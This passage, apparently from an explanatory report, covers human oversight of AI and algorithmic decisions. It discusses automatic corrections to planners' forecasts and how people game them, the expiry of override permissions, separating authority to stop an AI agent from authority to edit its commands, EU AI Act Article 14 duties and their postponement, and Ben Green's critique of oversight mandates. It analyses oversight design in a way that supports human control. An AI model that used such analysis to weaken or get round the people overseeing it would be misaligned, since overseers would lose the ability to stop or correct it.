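Fildes and colleagues warn that automatic corrections may demotivate forecasters, who could put less effort into a figure they expect the software to change. The worry is reasonable, but their simulations couldn't test it because the staff had made their adjustments without knowing about any correction. A company can reduce the risk by correcting only where the evidence is strong. At the manufacturers, this would mean shrinking upward adjustments and leaving downward ones alone. The company could also show planners the corrected figure as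 a suggestion, let them decide, and then check whether they do better.

People may also try to get around a correction. Suppose a planner wants to add 100 units and knows that the software applies only 45% of each raise. The planner can enter 222 to get the full 100. If most planners do this and the company re-estimates the correction, the fraction will fall towards 20%, and the software will then apply too little of the raises entered by colleagues who don't exaggerate. One defence is to judge planners on the figures they enter, before any correction, so that exaggerating damages their own records.

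Training or a new version of the AI can make a correction outdated. For example, a rule that applies 45% of every promotion-based raise will apply too much once the software accounts for promotions itself.

Permissions for yes-or-no decisions go out of date too, even if the reviewers don't change. In the invoice example, the AI was wrong 10% of the time. If a new version is wrong only 5% of the time and the reviewers keep the same detection and false-alarm rates, the share of their overrides that are right falls from 62.5% to 44%. At these rates, overrides reach the 71% break-even point only if the AI is wrong at least one time in seven. A company should therefore give each permission an expiry date and retest it whenever the AI changes.

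### Stopping a system and editing its output

The authority to stop a system should be separate from the authority to edit what it produces, because the costs of a mistake are so different. Suppose that stopping an AI agent prevents a loss of £20,000 if the reviewer is right, and causes a £100 delay if the reviewer is wrong. The break-even point is

100 / (20,000 + 100) = 0.5%

So the company should permit these stops even if only one in 200 is justified. Editing the agent's commands is riskier than stopping it, since a reviewer's edit can introduce a new error that nobody else checks for. A company could sensibly let everyone who works with the agent stop it, but let only a few trained people change its commands or start it again.

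Stopping can cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one. Designers need to define a safe stopping point in advance and test whether the agent can reach it. If a delay could do serious harm, as in emergency medicine, the break-even point for stopping may be much higher.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between these powers. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. Those assigned to oversight must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and, separately, to stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware that people tend to rely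 on such systems too much.

When some systems identify a person from biometric data, such as their face, the organisation can't act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

These duties limit which remedies an organisation can use. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override "in any particular situation", so a ban on whole classes of overrides, or a formula that applies only half of an overseer's change, would be hard to reconcile with it. But the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and only to the people assigned to oversight. An employer could probably restrict most recruiters' overrides of a hiring tool if trained overseers kept full authority. Requiring overseers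 to give reasons, or giving them better information, is easier to fit with the law because the overseer still makes the decision. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, so evidence that overrides reduce profit would not be a good reason to remove the power to override.

The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them, and came into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

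| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. By October 2026, only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

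### Green's case against oversight mandates

Requiring human oversight by law doesn't make it effective. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so letting them override an algorithm doesn't by itself improve the results. Second, as a result, the policies offer false reassurance, which makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. When something goes wrong, frontline staff may get the blame, although they didn't choose the algorithm and had little chance of catching its mistakes.

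Lack of time is part of the problem. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green telling the Financial Times that overseers are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. An official with 30 seconds per case may have full legal authority to override but too little time to decide when to use it.

Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee algorithms well. Managers' cuts to sales forecasts often improved them, and some bail judges seem to have done better than the algorithm they overrode. But these successes depended on who made the override and on the kind of decision, which supports Green's objection to assuming that oversight works wherever the law requires it.

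Green would shift the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the plan to public review. An agency with no records of overrides could start gathering that evidence by having its staff decide past cases with known outcomes, seeing the algorithm's recommendations and taking only as much time as they would have on the job.
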